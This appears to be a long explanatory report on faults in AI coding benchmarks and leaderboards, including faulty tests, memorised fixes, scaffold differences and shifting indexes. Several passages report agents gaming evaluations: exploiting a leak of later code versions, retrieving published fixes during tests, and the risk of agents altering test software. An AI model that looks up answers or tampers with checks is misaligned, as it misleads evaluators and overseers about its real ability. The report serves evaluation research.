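In a public discussion, one member of the SWE-bench team called the leak a "classic bug" and said the team had thought its existing code hid the later versions. Another wrote that the team had read many records of agents at work but had not noticed the problem, because only recent models had begun to exploit it. The maintainers removed the later versions and released new containers (the packaged environments in which the tasks run). They also said they were building a website where anyone could read and search the agents' records.

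The maintainers said the effect was limited to a tiny fraction of agents and runs. A critic replied that this estimate came from a quick preliminary search and that nobody had a method for checking the old runs automatically. The maintainers did not announce a re-run of the existing entries in that discussion, and those entries stayed on the leaderboard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, downloaded the leaderboard's data on 30 July 2026 and found 134 entries with results for each task, all from 2023 to 2025. At least one older score was apparently unchanged. The best entry using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 62.8% in September 2025, and the 2026 data include an entry for the same model that solved 314 of 500 tasks, which is also 62.8%.

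Most of the affected entries came from outside teams, so re-running them would have required those teams' scaffolds, many of which are private. The maintainers could have searched the saved records for signs of the leak and labelled the entries where they found any. No one knows how much the leak raised any entry's score.

### A common scaffold with release numbers

Two months before the leak became known, the maintainers had released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. It gives every model the same command line and simple loop, with no special tools. In November 2026, SWE-bench's website showed these runs as the default view of Verified. Visitors could switch to the full table of agents, and a mark identified runs the maintainers had performed or checked themselves.

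Models are much easier to compare when they use the same scaffold. Among the older entries, Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet paired with nine different scaffolds, solving between 168 and 317 tasks. That is a spread of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 across the top thirty. Different teams submitted these entries at different times, so the scaffold may not account for the full spread.

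Each result in the default view has a release number, which is the version of mini-SWE-agent that produced it. SWE-bench's maintainers warn on the Verified page that results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. Release 1.x extracts the model's commands from its text and sets the temperature to zero where the model allows it. Release 2.x has the model issue commands through a structured interface and leaves the temperature at its default. The maintainers documented this change, unlike the silent changes on some other leaderboards. But the release number identifies only the scaffold, not which containers a run used or whether the run came before or after the leak was fixed.

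Teams proposed their own results for the full table of agents through pull requests to a public repository. In September 2025 Martinez and Franch described the barriers to entry as minimal. Companies had submitted 74 of the 133 entries on Verified and universities 42, with the rest from mixed teams, open-source groups and unidentified submitters. Submitters did not have to describe their systems, and 18 entries named no model. A team could test several models and submit only its best result, as developers had done on Chatbot Arena.

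### OpenAI's audit

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks.

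OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each selected task. If any engineer reported a problem, another team checked it.

OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the issue had not requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

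An example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for one of pylint's tools to show type information in diagrams. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails as soon as the tests start.

One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that check for fixes the task doesn't ask for. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only the third, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem but fail the tests for the other two.

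### The ceiling on scores

The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 hardest tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

If no system could pass any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score, 80.9%, corresponds to about 404 tasks, so the leading model would already have solved 97% of the sound ones. Flawed tasks would account for 82 of its roughly 96 failures, or 86%.

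A ceiling like this also makes progress look smaller than it is. During the six months that OpenAI described, the score rose by only six points, but the number of sound tasks left to solve would have fallen by two-thirds, from about 44 to 14.

Systems sometimes passed tasks with faulty tests, so the ceiling was not absolute. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on the official leaderboard had together solved 449 tasks, 31 more than the 418 that OpenAI's audit left as sound. These entries must therefore have passed at least 31 of the 82 faulty tasks between them. A model might pass such a task by guessing the required function name from the project's conventions or remembering it from training.

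To measure how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu made their own list of overly strict tasks. They gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both answers were no. On tasks that earlier human reviews had already classified, this method identified 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

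It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified. On average, the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. A model that solved the same 31% of the 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty, and all of the other tasks, would score about 89%, so the leaders still had some room to improve.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the strict tests and re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed them; 61% passed. Each of the top 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 points. Some of that gain may be undeserved, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

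A correction of this size would matter for the ranking because the leading entries are so close. In July 2026 the top two had both solved 396 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could separate them. Liu and colleagues compared each entry in the top thirty with the next one, task by task, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

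### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and called it "relatively low". They found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries had solved, examined 40, and judged 14 of those (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Including tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

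| | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Estimate for all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 | 14 (35%) | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 | 82 (59.4%) | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | 500, by AI judges | 117 (23%) | 23% |

OpenAI's estimate is higher mainly because its reviewers judged more of the hard tasks faulty. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would have been faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Leniency alone doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain tried to be strict to estimate an upper limit. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, which may have exposed faults that fewer reviewers would have missed.

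Aggarwal and Hu's figure is higher still, partly because their judges flagged a task if some reasonable fix would fail, even if most agents chose a fix that passed. OpenAI started from tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it would have missed most of these.

METR's review seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its developers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. But with such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The developers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers, since they could reject a working fix for its style.

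Some of the unsolved tasks are simply difficult. Of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten entries solved, reviewers in 2024 had rated a third as taking more than an hour, compared with about 9% of the whole benchmark.

### Memorised fixes

The projects in SWE-bench and their official fixes are public, so any developer who trains a model on code from GitHub is likely to include some of them. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes list it under version 4.1.

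Faulty tests, like wrong answer keys, reward memorization. If GPT-5.2 had solved all 31 tasks only because it had memorized the fixes, this would have added 6.2 points to its score.

OpenAI then tested three models from different companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 questioned each model over up to 15 turns and tried to get it to reveal details of the task or the fix. GPT-5 had been given the official fix, so a second AI model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

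All three models had memorized some of the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the issue about Django usernames and the exact change to the pattern. Claude named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that a third fix had added, but placed them slightly too early in the function. OpenAI still calls this the exact fix.

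This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks or fixes. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted for it doesn't necessarily use it when solving the task. The examples therefore don't show how much contamination had raised any model's score.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, set out in October 2026 what evidence each kind of contamination claim needs. They distinguish three routes by which answers can reach a system:

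- *Training.* The tasks and solutions were public before the model's training data ended.
- *Retrieval.* The agent could find the answers while it was being tested, on the web or in local files.
- *Leakage from the harness or scaffold.* The software itself put answers into the prompt, the examples or another place where they don't belong.

For each benchmark, Yang and colleagues rate every route by which answers could leak as open, partly open, closed or unknown, and they never treat missing evidence as proof that a route is closed. They record separately whether anyone has confirmed that answers got through. They applied this method to nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on a range of benchmarks. None of the 27 ratings was "closed", but they could confirm leaks in only four of the nine setups, all involving the harness or scaffold.

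SWE-bench was not among the four. The leaderboard uses a 50-task version of Verified, for which they rated training as partly open, retrieval as open and leakage as unknown. They also ran 40 web searches about 20 of its tasks. In 35 of the searches, the first ten results included a page about the task, and in seven the official solution was directly reachable. An agent with web access could therefore have found some answers, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

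Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models' behaviour showed signs that they had memorised the tasks. Earlier researchers had reported that models correctly named the file that needed fixing much more often on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks. Memorisation might explain this, but Verified's issues are also unusually clear because reviewers selected them for clarity. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues paired each SWE-bench task with a similar fix that came from the same project but was not in the benchmark. They excluded pairs in which either issue revealed the file's name, which left 100 pairs.

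| Model | Right file in first three guesses, SWE-bench | Same, matched tasks | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 points (−3 to +23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 points (−7 to +21) |

Both models did better on the SWE-bench tasks, but the intervals for both differences include zero. Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. In a second test, they asked the models to reproduce lines from the official fixes. They drew no conclusion from this test because the scoring program missed four of the five genuine matches that human readers found.

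These results don't contradict OpenAI's. The matched tasks were also public, so a model may have memorised them too, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. Yang and colleagues also tested different models, neither of which was set up to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's transcripts are better evidence that particular models had memorised particular fixes. The matched comparison comes closer to measuring how memorisation affects performance, and it shows no effect distinguishable from chance.

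The September 2025 leak is the only clear case of agents getting answers during a SWE-bench test. It happened on the main benchmark, which was not among the nine setups that Yang and colleagues examined. There is also evidence that models had seen some of the solutions during training, but not yet enough to estimate how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

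## 2025 to 2026: SWE-Bench Pro, from replacement to retraction

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, having designed it to avoid both memorised fixes and unfair tests. OpenAI later recommended it in place of SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months after making that recommendation, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

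### What Scale changed

SWE-Bench Pro tasks are much like SWE-bench tasks. Each requires a patch that passes two groups of tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | private, for later checks on overfitting |
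| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private code | private, but Scale publishes scores |

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL. These let anyone use the code, but a company that distributes software built on it must release its own source code on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter AI companies from training on the projects. This protects less than secrecy, because outsiders can't check whether a company trained on them anyway. The fixes also remain on the web, where an agent can look them up during a test.

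The commercial tasks don't have that weakness because Scale bought the code from start-ups and nobody has published the fixes. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. Scale presents the lower figure as a better measure of how models handle unfamiliar code, though the start-ups' projects may be harder to work on.

Scale also made the tasks larger. In Verified, 161 of the 500 official fixes change only one or two lines. Scale excluded fixes of fewer than ten lines, and the official fixes in Pro average 107 lines across four files. No project supplies much more than 100 tasks, so none dominates as Django does in Verified.

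To make the tests fairer, Scale had people rewrite the task descriptions. Each one has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names of functions that the tests call. In one task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, the problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no information. The requirements add that the new function must be called `stage_from_google_books` and that the program must log a warning if Google returns more than one book. A list like this would have made the pylint task in Verified fair.

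Software engineers built the test environments by hand. Scale ran the official fixes several times and dropped any task whose tests gave inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task description.

Deng and colleagues also tested the models without the details that Scale's staff had added to the tasks. With only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject working solutions, though some of it may reflect real failures, because the added requirements also tell the agent what to build. Either way, about two-thirds of the models' successes depended on the added text, and an error in it could make a task unfair.

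### The recommendation and the audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 because of its contamination results. It had questioned models about the new tasks, as it had done with Verified, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. OpenAI called the benchmark "not perfect" and meant it to serve until new evaluations were ready. It had little obvious commercial reason to promote Scale's work, since Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) had reported the end of the two companies' collaboration the previous summer. But contamination was only one of OpenAI's two complaints about Verified. The other concerned the tests, and OpenAI did not report an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tests until July.

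That audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

- *Supervised agents.* AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
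- *Engineers.* Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a judgement from the description, the tests and the official fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* demand details of the implementation that the description doesn't mention.
- *Underspecified descriptions* leave out behaviour that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
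- *Weak tests* check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- *Misleading descriptions* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Scale had written its requirements to prevent the first two problems, but the rewriting itself can cause the fourth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description of one Open Library task specified one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

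The two reviews agreed fairly well on the kind of fault, and their judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews may have missed some weak tests, because OpenAI did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help identify tests that reject good fixes but not tests that accept bad ones, since accepting a bad fix does not produce a failure.

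OpenAI's earlier estimate for Verified was lower, at 16.4% or more, but that audit covered only difficult tasks, while the new filter covered every public task. The difference therefore doesn't prove that SWE-Bench Pro was the worse benchmark.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, but didn't name a replacement this time. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June.

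### How a model could score 80.3%

OpenAI reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, more than either review left unflagged.

| | Supervised agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
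| Highest score if every broken task is impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes still to explain | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so those 30 or 69 tasks were never impossible. Even if the best model passed all of them, it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes the model solved every sound task.

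The model may have passed some of the broken tasks by guessing what the tests required. Aggarwal and Hu had found that leading agents passed 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a model would pass more than 50 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that were broken mainly for reasons other than weak tests, enough to close the gap. Memorised fixes would also help. So the score alone doesn't show that any model looked up an answer.

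The evidence for that comes from Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) reports Cursor's results from running models on SWE-Bench Pro twice. In the second run, the agents could not reach the projects' later history or most of the internet, where the official fixes were available.

| Model | Standard environment | Closed environment | Difference |
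|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 point |

An AI auditor also read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 400 tasks. The model solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the closed environment, so it could apparently have solved most of those 400 without copying. The share of copied answers therefore overstates how much copying raised the score.

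With access closed, Opus 4.8 solved about 534 tasks. That is three more than the agents' review left as sound and 52 more than the engineers' review did, and weak tests could explain either difference. For this model, the comparison supports the view that looking up fixes had a large effect. Weak tests plausibly had an effect too, but it is unmeasured because OpenAI counted the tasks where an incomplete fix could pass and did not report how many incomplete fixes had passed.

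Cursor's 14 points can't be subtracted from the 80.3% in OpenAI's post, because that score came from a different run. Retrieval also varied with the model and the prompt. Jain found that gaps were generally smaller for GPT models, and that models tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. The closed environment may also have lowered scores by blocking legitimate use of documentation as well as access to fixes.

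Cursor had a commercial interest in the comparison because Composer competes with Claude, but it published the results even though Composer's score fell more than Claude's. Jain wrote that Cursor did not consider Composer's standard score reliable. Cursor also promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code.

### A closed test environment from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had released Humanity's Last Exam with Scale, also found agents retrieving existing fixes. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS describes blocking the agent's access to GitHub and removing the project's earlier and later history, which is restored only for grading. CAIS published the modified tasks and warned that stronger models might still find ways round the restrictions.

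The CAIS copy corrects the environment to deal with retrieval during evaluation, but it doesn't repair the task descriptions and tests that OpenAI later judged broken.

CAIS runs every model with the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no special tools. In CAIS's results, two leading models rank in the opposite order from Scale's leaderboard.

| Model | Scale's leaderboard | Developer's own figure | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
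|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 59.1% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 53.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 7.2 points on Scale's leaderboard and trails by 6.2 in the CAIS results. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The scaffold explains part of it. GPT-5.4's score rose to 54.7% when CAIS ran it with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Switching the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from Terminus-2 to Codex raised its score from 38.3% to 50.7%.

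Closing the environment may also have contributed, but CAIS did not publish a comparison of the same model and scaffold in open and closed environments, so its results can't confirm the size of the effect Cursor measured.

### DeepSWE

Datacurve, a company that produces coding data, also audited SWE-Bench Pro and offered its own benchmark. VentureBeat reported that the audit found wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials reviewed. A trial is one attempt by one model, so this figure is not another estimate of the share of broken tasks. For example, a task with an overly strict test still produces a correct verdict when the agent's fix is wrong.

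Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve commissioned new changes instead of collecting old ones from GitHub, and it never offered the new changes to the projects, so there is no published fix to memorise or retrieve. The tests are also new and, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal names or structure. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, notes that agents work without internet access and that each model runs the full set four times.

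The approach follows fairly directly from the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, but Datacurve has an interest in promoting it because the company makes newly commissioned tasks. Hand-written tests can have faults too, and Datacurve soon had to correct its own.

*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve's June announcement of the correction, describes changes to how agents run and how the harness scores them. Datacurve removed tests that gave inconsistent results and fixed software packages whose versions had drifted. Agents now save their finished work, and the harness transfers it to a clean environment before testing it, so an agent cannot pass by altering the test software. Datacurve also hid the projects' later history. It searched for published changes that resembled its tasks, found none, and concluded that no agent had benefited from that history in version 1.

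It then ran ten combinations of model and effort setting on the new version. The table shows six of them.

| Model and effort setting | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 70% | 67% | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 58% | 59% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 56% | 52% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 48% | 54% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% | −1.8 |
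| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% | +9.1 |

The order at the top stayed the same, as Datacurve reported. Lower down, Gemini 3.5 Flash overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a clear margin, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort passed GPT-5.4. These were new runs, so part of each change is chance. But chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's 9-point rise, because the published margin of error is only 2 points each way.

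The published margins cover only variation between runs. A 60% score from a single run of 113 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks.

Datacurve handled the correction well in other respects. It gave the revised benchmark a new version number, kept both sets of scores on the page and explained the changes. It also disclosed that 73 of Claude Fable 5's 2,260 trials did not finish because a US government directive suspended access to the model partway through.

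But a version number specifies only the tasks, not the rest of the setup. By October 2026 developers were reporting their own scores on version 1.1, and LLM Reference lists the scaffolds they used. Google used mini-SWE-agent, as Datacurve does, while the Chinese company Moonshot ran its Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code. In a table that combines these scores, the differences reflect scaffolds as well as models.

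### Several setups in one column

This problem is worse on Scale's own leaderboard. Its first results came from runs that limited agents to 50 steps and $2 per task. In October 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) acknowledged that these limits were holding models back and announced new runs with 250 steps and no spending limit, changes that had a large effect.

| Model | 50 steps, $2 per task | 250 steps, no cost limit |
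|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

Sonnet 4's score more than doubled. It trailed GPT-5 by 8 points under the old limits and was slightly ahead under the new ones. Scores under the old limits had partly reflected how efficiently a model worked, which may matter to someone who pays for the model but is separate from whether it can eventually complete the task.

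The change also affects the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% that OpenAI quoted. The starting figure is GPT-5's score at medium effort under the old limits. At high effort under the new limits, the same model reached 41.8%, so 18.5 of the 57 points did not require a better model.

GPT-5's reported score varied even under the same limits. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page lists an initial 250-step score of 36.3%, marked as subject to change. The main leaderboard later showed 41.8%.

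By October 2026 Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* listed 25 results in a single column. Grey type marked those from the 50-step setup, and an asterisk marked those that used mini-SWE-agent instead of SWE-agent, the fuller scaffold Scale had used at first. A careful reader could tell the setups apart, but Scale numbered the results from 1 to 25 regardless of setup. Anyone who copied the scores into another table could lose the grey type.

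The top five results all used mini-SWE-agent, and the rest used SWE-agent. Most of the newest models were among these five, so the higher scores may come from the models, the scaffold or both. Scale had reported that the two scaffolds gave comparable results, but only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking one model isn't enough, because in the CAIS results changing the scaffold affected some GPT models far more than others.

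Some of the lower results also look odd. GPT-5.2 ranks sixteenth with 29.9%, about 12 points behind the older GPT-5. GLM-4.6 scored 9.7%, although its predecessor, GLM-4.5, scored 35.5% in Scale's initial 250-step runs. A 50-step limit could explain both gaps.

GPT-5.2's margin of error is also odd. Scale gives it as ±2.15 points, the same as for three models that scored between 9% and 12%. The usual formula gives ±3.3 points for a score of 29.9% on 731 tasks. A margin of ±2.15 is close to correct for GLM-4.6, so it may have been copied to the other entries by mistake.

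Under Scale's stated rule, a model's rank depends on whether confidence intervals overlap, as in Arena's rule for a model's best rank. The top three models score 61.5%, 59.1% and 55.0%, and their published intervals overlap, so all three should share first place, but the leaderboard numbers them 1, 2 and 3.

### Scale's corrections

Scale AI corrected the benchmark before OpenAI's audit. On 9 February 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's recommendation, it removed some of the tests, according to the news list in its *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository. Some of the removed tests were out of date, including ones that passed only if the year was 2025, and others should never have been in the benchmark.

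A test that works only in 2025 fails every patch evaluated on or after 1 January 2026, even a correct one. The same agent could therefore have scored lower in January than in December, and higher again after the correction. Scale announced the removal, but the entry doesn't give the number of tests or tasks affected, and in February the repository had no numbered releases. Readers can't tell from a leaderboard score which version of the tests produced it.

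The leaderboard page had changed little by late October, more than three months after OpenAI's retraction. It still described a public set of 731 tasks, the same number OpenAI had audited, and did not mention the audit. Its introduction still listed the top models' scores as around 23%, although the leader on the same page had 61.5%.

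## 2025 to 2026: evaluators that run the tests themselves

On Scale AI's leaderboard, two neighbouring scores could come from different scaffolds and step limits. Some organisations avoid this by running every model themselves under one setup. Hugging Face had done this for open models since 2023, and by 2026 Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation were doing it for the leading commercial models too. Developers then can't pick a scaffold that favours their model or leave out tasks it does badly on. The evaluator makes those choices instead, and whenever it changes one, older scores may no longer be comparable with new ones.

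### Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified

Developers tested their models on different subsets of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358, so it would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. For 489 tasks the range is 73.4% to 75.6%. Two models with reported scores of 75%, one on each subset, could therefore be up to four points apart on the full set.

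Epoch AI tests every model on the same 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. It explains on its page for the benchmark that the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. To estimate the effect of leaving them out, it used GPT-5 Mini's results from the official leaderboard, where the model solved 59.9% of all 500 tasks and 59.8% of the 484. The difference could be as large as 3.2 points for a model that solves all 484 tasks and none of the 16, but it should usually be far smaller, because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in official runs.

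Epoch AI also fixes the rest of the setup:

- *Prompt.* Every model receives the issue, the project's code, a list of tools and a token budget. The prompt tells the model not to change the tests. Otherwise a model might rename a function, update the tests to match and then fail the official ones.
- *Tools.* The model gets a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style.
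- *Limits.* A run can use 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of earlier text that it reads again from a cache. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in abnormal runs, such as when they were stuck in a loop.
- *Environment.* The agent has no network access and can't see the project's history after the date of the issue, so it can't look up the official fix.

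Another evaluator could reasonably have decided differently. The editing tools may work best with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though Epoch AI chose these tools partly because other developers often adopt them. Epoch AI also publishes some runs with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, so readers still have to check which scaffold produced a score.

Epoch AI gives each state of this setup a version number and keeps a dated log.

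| Version | Date (2026) | Change | Effect on existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 12 February | New scaffold, environments and token limits | Scores rose markedly, so Epoch AI re-ran key models |
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | Newer release of Inspect, the evaluation software | None expected |
| 2.0.2 | 13 February | Claude Code and Codex added, token count corrected for Google's models, new tools for recent OpenAI models | None expected |
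| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Tidier code for giving tools to recent OpenAI models | None expected |

The token correction in 2.0.2 could have affected scores, because the old code did not properly count the tokens that Google's models used for reasoning and so gave them a larger budget than other models. Epoch AI judged the correction harmless because it had not yet tested any of the affected models on the new setup. For 2.0.1 and 2.0.3, Epoch AI wrote in the log only that it expected no effect, and it reported no comparison runs to confirm this.

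Version 2.0.0 changed the scaffold, environment and token limits at once, so differences between a model tested in January and another tested in March would have reflected these changes as well as ability. Epoch AI therefore re-ran the most important models, and its default chart now shows only results from 2.0.0 onwards. As a result, the chart has a shorter history, with gaps where Epoch AI did not re-run a model. Readers also can't tell which of the three changes raised the scores.

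A uniform setup also leaves the tasks as they were. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### An index whose ingredients change

Artificial Analysis runs a range of benchmarks and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. It gives all models the same prompts, but developers still have some influence, because it uses any temperature they recommend and lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. Some entries cover more than one model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, appears "with fallback", meaning that another model takes over some of the tasks.

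The index went through nine versions in 2026. The table shows those that changed which tests it included.

| Version | Tests that left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Leading models had nearly mastered them |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench, and the old versions of three agent tests | IFBench no longer separated leading models; the newer agent tests were harder |
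| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | Leading models had nearly mastered it |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Harder tasks and more private tests |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt | None in the version history |

The case for the January change was strong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% on AIME 2025. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, has invested in Artificial Analysis.)

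Each replacement lowered the scores of models that had not changed.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (version 3.0) | 51 (version 4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 (version 3.0) | 48 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 (version 3.0) | 49 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 (version 4.3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1) | 50 (version 4.3) |
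| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (version 4.1) | 47 (version 4.3) |

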